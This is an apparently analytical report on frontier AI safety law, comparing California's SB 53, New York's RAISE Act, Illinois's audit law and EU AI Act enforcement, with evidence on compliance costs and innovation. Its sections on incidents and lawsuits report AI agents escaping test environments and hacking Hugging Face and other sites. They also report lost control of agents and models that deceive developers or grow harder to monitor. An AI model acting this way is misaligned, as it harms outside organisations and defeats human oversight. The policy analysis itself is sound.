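Newsom suggested evaluating a system's actual risks regardless of its size, but someone has to test a model to identify its risks. Without a threshold, every small developer would have to run expensive tests, or a regulator would have to guess which models to examine. A threshold based on research spending would still miss a dangerous model from a small developer.

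The best replacement is probably a compute threshold combined with a power to designate individual models below it, as the EU has. The regulator could use this power when a cheap test or an incident raised concerns. This approach would still miss some dangerous models, particularly those nobody outside the company that built them had heard of.

### Which predictions can be checked

Some predictions made in 2024 did not depend on the bill becoming law. Wiener warned that voluntary commitments "may shift and change" under competitive pressure. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is a clear example. Anthropic predicted that Congress would not act in time, and there is still no federal law with similar duties.

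Anthropic also expected AI to have the potential for serious misuse in as little as one to three years, a period that ends in August 2027. The evidence for this so far is mixed, because it is much more direct for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Anthropic thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had established best practices. That timeline now seems optimistic, since evidence about which safety practices work was still limited in February 2026.

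Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. It started from three existing models that had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but the bill applied that threshold only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Even if the number of models above that threshold tripled, this would not show that the number covered by the bill would have tripled, or that any belonged to start-ups.

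Nobody can check whether SB 1047 would have led developers to leave California, stop releasing open-weight models or prevent an accident. SB 53 provides only a weak test of the first two predictions. It requires neither an outside audit nor the ability to shut a model down, so companies that stay in California under SB 53 might still have left under SB 1047.

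## Disclosure and audit laws in California, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put their recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

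The biggest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. California's SB 53 makes these frameworks binding but leaves most of their content to the company. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the law.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages the risk that a model used by its own staff evades oversight.

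The law specifies which subjects a developer must address, but not what approach it must take to them. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to outside testing, but it could probably comply even if that approach involves very little outside testing.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outsiders were involved. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

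Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

1. Someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
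3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

Only the fourth covers near misses.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal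 violations.

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones also have duties under the law.

### How a broken promise would reach court

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that outside experts will spend four weeks testing whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. A rival then announces a launch, and the developer releases its own model after one week of testing.

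A developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. If it also states publicly that it followed the framework, it commits a second violation, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

Someone then has to notice the breach. The transparency report must describe the outside testers' involvement, but a summary could easily leave out how long they spent testing. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security details, though it must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the original for five years. The person most likely to expose the breach is therefore an employee on the safety team who goes to the attorney general.

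The case would be fairly easy to prove, because the company promised four weeks in its framework and its records would show one. A court could impose fines of up to $2 million for the two violations. SB 53 doesn't provide for an order to withdraw the model, so the attorney general would have to seek one under another law.

However, the developer could have avoided the case by changing its framework first. Because it has 30 days to publish a change, it could apparently have shortened the test, released the model and announced the change afterwards. It could also have promised only "appropriate" outside testing, which would have made a breach much harder for the attorney general to prove.

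### What New York and Illinois add

New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the act close to California's law. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

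Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. It was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The main differences between the three laws are:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
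| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Large developers must register and pay fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's most important addition may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It could perhaps use this power to specify how much detail a framework must contain, without new legislation. It will also assess large developers and publish a report every year, according to Government Technology. Large developers will have to pay a share of the cost of running this system and tell the department who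 owns them before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

In practice, a developer that operates in all three states will have to meet the shorter deadlines. If it discovered an incident on 1 March 2027, it would have to tell New York and Illinois by 4 March, and could send much the same report to California by 16 March. Illinois also defines the start of the reporting period more clearly: it begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's period begins when the developer "discovers" an incident, but the law does not define the word, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. A developer might argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation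 ended.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets rules for the audits, though the engrossed text described here may differ in detail from the version the governor signed. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on what it finds. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

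An audit would probably have caught the developer that tested for one week instead of four, though perhaps not until months after the release. But the auditor only checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. If the framework had promised one week, the developer would have passed. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

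### Frameworks and alleged violations in the first year

The best-documented dispute over SB 53 so far concerns OpenAI, which published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. The framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to assign each risk a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards.

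The Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies, alleges that OpenAI published no such levels for three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It argues that each omission broke the law, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian account of a Fortune story. OpenAI denies this, saying that it assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and that the newer document explains how those practices fit the legal requirements.

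OpenAI may have done the assessments without publishing them, so the missing levels alone do not prove that it skipped them. The Midas Project's complaint about loss of control is harder to answer. The group says that the Preparedness Framework contains no separate assessment of that risk, so an assessment under the older framework might not have satisfied the newer one.

The dispute also shows that a published framework gives outsiders something to check. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have departed from its framework without breaking a law of this kind. But the Midas Project could compare only public documents, and settling the dispute would probably require an auditor or a subpoena.

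### Incidents that the law did not cover

In February 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its reporting system and was giving developers interim contact details, according to Mondaq. Nobody outside the state government can tell how many incidents developers have reported since then, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027.

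California's SB 53 did not require anyone to report the best-known incident of the year, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. The attack killed and injured nobody, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion.

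Only the fourth category, on deception, might have applied. The public broadcaster KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This may overstate the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skills. But OpenAI's agents would also have had to deceive the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a hard standard to meet.

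According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or an incident in May in which agents that Reuters linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in almost the same words as California, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference to any incident that California's definition left out.

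In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It called for developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted better protection against models that get around a developer's own security. The company had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have been trying to repair its reputation, but the amendment would address a gap in the law.

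### The lawsuit against OpenAI

There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but press accounts mention only claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, both of which predate SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

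Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

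According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

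Opponents of new mandates can cite this case as evidence that existing law is enough. Bonta is asking for a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and SB 53 provides for neither remedy. But he did not sue until four months after the attack, and a court may decide that old laws on nuisance and unfair competition do not apply. General laws also set no deadline for a developer to report that it has lost control of its agents.

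Disclosure laws and laws against deception can work together. A deception claim requires a misleading statement, and SB 53 makes developers publish many safety statements that they might otherwise have kept vague or private.

### How much a $1 million fine deters

In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, about $124,000 a minute, a company would take in $1 million in roughly eight minutes. The table below applies the same rate to the maximum fines under other laws and bills.

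| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| SB 1047, first violation, if training compute cost $200 million | $20 million | 2.7 hours |
| RAISE Act before the amendments, later violations | $30 million | 4 hours |
| EU AI Act, at 3% of turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days |

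The original RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendments cut both fines by 90%, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

A fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more by breaking the rule than by following it. Suppose a promised test would delay a launch by two weeks. The company in the example earns $2.5 billion in two weeks, so a delay that cost it 1% of that revenue would cost $25 million. If it had a one in four chance of being caught and fined $1 million for skipping the test, its expected fine would be $250,000. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to make skipping the test unprofitable.

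The law may deter more than this. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might impose several fines for one episode. A lawsuit would bring bad publicity and expose internal documents. SB 53 also leaves other legal claims intact, and a victim's lawyers could cite a broken promise as evidence that the developer was careless. A company that wants business from hospitals and governments may care far more about these consequences than the fine.

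But the same company would have had reason to keep its promises without SB 53. The fine is too small to matter much to a large developer in a close race, or after a catastrophe, when the developer would face far larger claims for compensation.

In the OpenAI lawsuit, Bonta is seeking an even smaller penalty for each violation, $2,500 from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. The state could ask the court to count violations differently, such as by each misleading statement, but a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company much more.

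### Whether disclosure can produce better rules

Supporters of SB 53 value it partly because legislators will learn from it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

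They propose trusting developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving governments the means to verify developers' claims. Legislators can then write stricter rules based on what they learn. One writer has since moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI.

A good argument for starting with disclosure is that it lets legislatures compare testing methods before regulating them. Suppose five developers publish different methods of testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon. If one method keeps missing abilities that users later find, a legislature could prohibit it. If the legislature had chosen a method at the start, all five might have used the bad one, and nobody would have had another method to compare it with.

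But this only works if the law requires the right evidence to be collected. The break-ins of 2026 were among the most informative events of the year, and SB 53 did not require any developer to report them. Mission Local points out that much of the public evidence about the Hugging Face attack came from outside researchers whom OpenAI chose to let in. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

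Verification is also limited so far. California does not require an auditor, and companies can redact what they publish. LAist reports that AI companies commonly call information a trade secret to avoid sharing it. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Bonta's office announced plans in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires should help, but a few specialists would have to check the claims of several very large companies.

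A more basic objection is that developers set their own standards. If one developer promises ten tests and runs nine, while another promises three and runs all three, only the first has broken the law, even though it ran three times as many tests. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise less.

Public comparison might instead push developers to commit to more testing, because a framework with three tests looks bad next to one with ten. This would only work if customers or journalists read the frameworks closely and understood them. A few minimum legal requirements, such as outside testing for biological risks before any release, would be more reliable. Such requirements could lock a poor testing method into law, but that risk is small if a requirement is basic and leaves the choice of test open.

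Audits are the most likely next step. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53 but predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern auditors. A federal law could override all of these state rules.

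SB 53 contains only a limited plan for using what the state learns. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department does not have to recommend whether the frameworks should meet a minimum standard, so the legislature would have to take up that question on its own.

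## The European Union's rules and the evidence on innovation

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American state laws. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the state cannot reject the framework as too weak. The European Commission can demand stronger safeguards, inspect a model or order it off the market. If mandates slow innovation as much as opponents claim, Europe is the obvious place to look for evidence, though the Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026.

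### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Any company that offers one in the EU must document it for regulators and for the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

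Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel of 60 independent experts can issue an alert by simple majority, which can prompt the Commission to designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

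Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to:

1. Evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks it could pose in the EU.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay.
4. Maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

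A developer can't work out from a word like "adequate" how much security it needs. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer goes through roughly these steps with a new model:

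1. It writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it defined in advance, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.
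5. It puts safeguards and security measures in place.
6. It sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model is safe enough to release.
7. It monitors the model after release and updates the report when something important changes.

The developer still sets its own risk tiers, as in California, but the AI Office can read the unredacted reasoning and challenge it. The Code also normally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. In step 4, the developer promises to stop, a commitment the White House Accord lacks.

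The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer knows, or should know, that its model was involved. A cybersecurity breach can count even if nobody dies and the damage is far below $1 billion, so the Code appears to cover the kind of break-in that California's definition left out.

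### Inspections, recalls and fines

The Commission usually begins by asking for information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model. It can then require safeguards, or order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, explains how an evaluation works. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its parameters and the computers that run it, including any access the developer gives its own staff. This is close to the "employee-like access" that Australia's parliamentary committee wants. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the evaluators. It can appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have had contracts with a developer in the previous twelve months.

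In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. In other cases, the developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the maximum for any smaller company is €15 million. For a company with €100 million in turnover, that would be 15% of a year's sales, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. Small developers that train a model big enough to be covered therefore have more to fear from the maximum than large ones do.

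The Commission has few staff to use these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them on its safety team and 34 on its compliance team. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of a Politico report. The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the whole office in the 2027 budget. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the job will probably take more than 150 people, and that EU pay scales compete badly with AI company salaries.

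The safety team has roughly two people for each model above the threshold, by Epoch AI's count. It would have fewer than one per model under Kumar and Manning's lowest forecast for 2028, even if it got all 38 new posts. The office could concentrate on the most capable models, as Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI recommends, but it would then rely on the other developers' own accounts of how safe their models are.

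In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners and some members of the European Parliament say the EU should be able to check what developers claim about the computation they used and the results of their tests. The AI Office has opened confidential channels through which whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models can help it find violations.

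### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission used its powers within a month. In late August it sent developers of the most advanced models questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Commission sent a second set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

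OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

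Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But she told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies don't always know what their agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Medicare incident showed the same weakness in Australia.

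On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models were under test when they broke out. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents away from real systems.

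According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official described a limit to the exemption. The Commission will not apply the Act during testing, but the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the Act works rather like liability for models under test, because the Commission could punish a developer after an escape but could not require it to build a stronger test environment beforehand.

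Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. This argument would let the Commission act earlier, but it is harder to reconcile with an exemption for research. The Code may support it, because its signatories promised to control risks during development as well as after release. But the Code is voluntary, and a court would probably give more weight to the Act. The EU could resolve this by amending the Act to cover risky internal testing.

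Enforcement could also lead to a trade dispute. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. If the Commission hesitates to fine OpenAI or Anthropic for this reason, the legal maximum fine will deter them less than it seems to.

### Models that reached Europe late

The most direct evidence on whether European rules keep AI models out of Europe is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK at the same time as the US and, if it did not, used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

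The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the dataset's 68 cases. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. If regulation caused the same share of cases in both markets, it led companies to delay or withhold about 9% of releases in the EU and 6% in the UK.

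Most of the barriers came from data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced greater barriers than text models. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so the gap between the two places probably comes from how regulators applied those laws. The researchers point to the EU's tougher enforcement and its slower progress in explaining how the law applies to language models.

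The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. Britain never waited for the model ranked highest at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked highest, but software developers there could use it from the start. Meta contributed disproportionately to the delays, postponing or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU. European law alone would have produced more similar rates across the four companies, so Meta's own choices must have mattered too.

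The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. This only weakly supports the Act, because its duties for general-purpose models had applied for just ten months of the eight years studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

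But delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies withheld a public release from Europe. Companies limited a few models to selected users, and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. The researchers suggest that US national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation.

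GovAI's reviewers gave the study extensive feedback, but it has not been through formal peer review. Its explanations rely partly on what companies said in public, and a company that isn't ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator. The dataset also covers only four large American companies, so it cannot show whether regulation discouraged anyone in Europe from starting a rival, or whether a smaller developer decided not to enter the EU.

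### What other regulations did to innovation

Users lose out when a product is released late, but the delay doesn't mean that anyone invented less. Economists have measured the effects of other laws on innovation more directly.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

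The fall in new apps probably matters more than the exits, since many apps in any store have hardly any users. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will be popular, so when developers launch half as many, some of the missing ones would have been hits. The researchers built this uncertainty into a model of how developers enter the market and how people choose between apps, and they estimate that in the long run the GDPR cuts both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. They do not put a value on the extra privacy. The study also relies heavily on comparing the market before and after the law, so other changes at the time could account for part of the drop.

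This result transfers poorly to frontier AI. A rule that costs every company $5,000 a year would drive out an app that earns $1,000 a year but would barely affect a developer spending $500 million on training. The AI Act's heavier duties currently apply to a few models, mostly from large companies. The result will become more relevant if computing gets cheaper and the 10^25 threshold starts to cover start-ups, which is a good reason to raise the threshold over time.

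Some of the GDPR's other effects soon faded. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of technology, such as tools for advertising or measuring traffic. Websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% in the week after enforcement began, but overall use had recovered by the end of 2018. Researchers who study the AI Act's early effects could likewise mistake a temporary reaction for a permanent one.

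Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied a different problem, a regulatory threshold that discourages growth. Many French labour regulations apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. If a firm with 49 employees invents a better product and has to hire more people to make it, it must then comply with all of those rules.

The economists matched French companies' records with their patents. The share of firms that innovate generally rises with size, but it drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for a firm's products rose for reasons outside its control, the firm normally innovated more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimated that the regulations act like a tax on profits of about 2.5% and reduce innovation across the French economy by more than 5%.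 In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the loss was mostly in minor improvements, not major breakthroughs.

The design is stronger than a comparison over time, because firms with 45 and 55 employees are otherwise quite alike. The size of the effect is specific to French labour law, but a similar effect could occur under AI laws with thresholds. Suppose California's heavier duties, which begin at $500 million in revenue, cost a company $10 million a year. A company near that threshold and growing by 50% a year would give up the profit on about $250 million of new sales by staying below it, so it would almost certainly keep growing. A company growing by 1% would give up the profit on only about $5 million, and might decide to stay small.

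Frontier developers have been growing quickly, so a revenue threshold should not hold many of them back. A compute threshold is easier to avoid, at least for models just above it. A developer planning to train a model with slightly more than 10^25 operations could use slightly fewer, avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk and lose very little quality. A developer planning to use 10^26 would have to cut its training compute by 90%. The threshold may therefore distort decisions about mid-sized models but should have little effect on the most capable ones.

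European legislators recognise, in a recital to a law amending the AI Act, that a company faces a sudden change when it outgrows the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, and they call for a smoother transition.

### What compliance costs

The cost of a mandate depends on how much a developer has to do beyond what it would have done anyway. Published estimates of that cost are rough and measure different things.

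When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9% of the system's value in total. These figures are for products such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. Companies have to do much the same paperwork whatever the product is worth, so the percentage should be much lower for a model that costs hundreds of millions to train.

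Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, tried to estimate the burden of a frontier AI law in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025). He asked several language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply. For an early version of New York's RAISE Act, they estimated roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and fewer after that. At $300 an hour, the first year would cost $330,000 to $840,000, or about 0.3% to 0.8% of a $100 million training budget.

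This method is creative but unreliable, because language models have no experience of complying with such a law. The estimate also covers only staff time, not the cost of the safety work itself, which is likely to be far larger under the EU's rules. The following table uses an assumed cost of $50 million a year per developer, made up of 60 specialists at $600,000 each and $14 million for computing and outside testers.

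| Yearly spending on training | Safety work as a share of it |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | 5% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% |

The $50 million figure is invented, and a small developer with one model would surely spend less. But the pattern should hold for any cost that doesn't grow with the size of the company. The figure also overstates the law's cost to the largest developers, who were already paying for much of this work before the Act applied. The extra cost of following the Code could be higher for Meta, which rejected it, than for Anthropic, which already published a framework and tested its models.

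Delay can cost a developer more than staff do. The Code suggests that outside evaluators will usually need at least 20 working days, or four weeks. In the earlier example, a two-week delay cost a company $25 million in revenue, so a four-week delay would cost it $50 million, as much as the whole safety programme in the table. A developer can avoid most of the delay by letting evaluators start before the model is finished, but it will have to repeat some tests if the model changes.

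### Whether clear rules encourage adoption

Supporters reply that regulation can also help innovation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Virkkunen argues it builds the trust on which innovation depends. She has also said that the Act gives innovators legal certainty, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A hospital may well be more willing to buy an AI system that has been independently tested, and a developer can plan more easily if it knows what the law requires. But Virkkunen is responsible for enforcing the Act, so her opinion isn't worth much without evidence.

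GovAI's release data provide a little evidence. The researchers think release delays may have fallen partly because European regulators explained how data protection law applies to language models. Another possible reason they give is that the developers became more commercial and built better legal departments. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

Medical devices provide better evidence, since American regulators have approved them for decades. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device with the companies that followed. The first waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer. Stern estimates that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. The wait was largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but it became considerably shorter once the regulator published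 objective guidelines.

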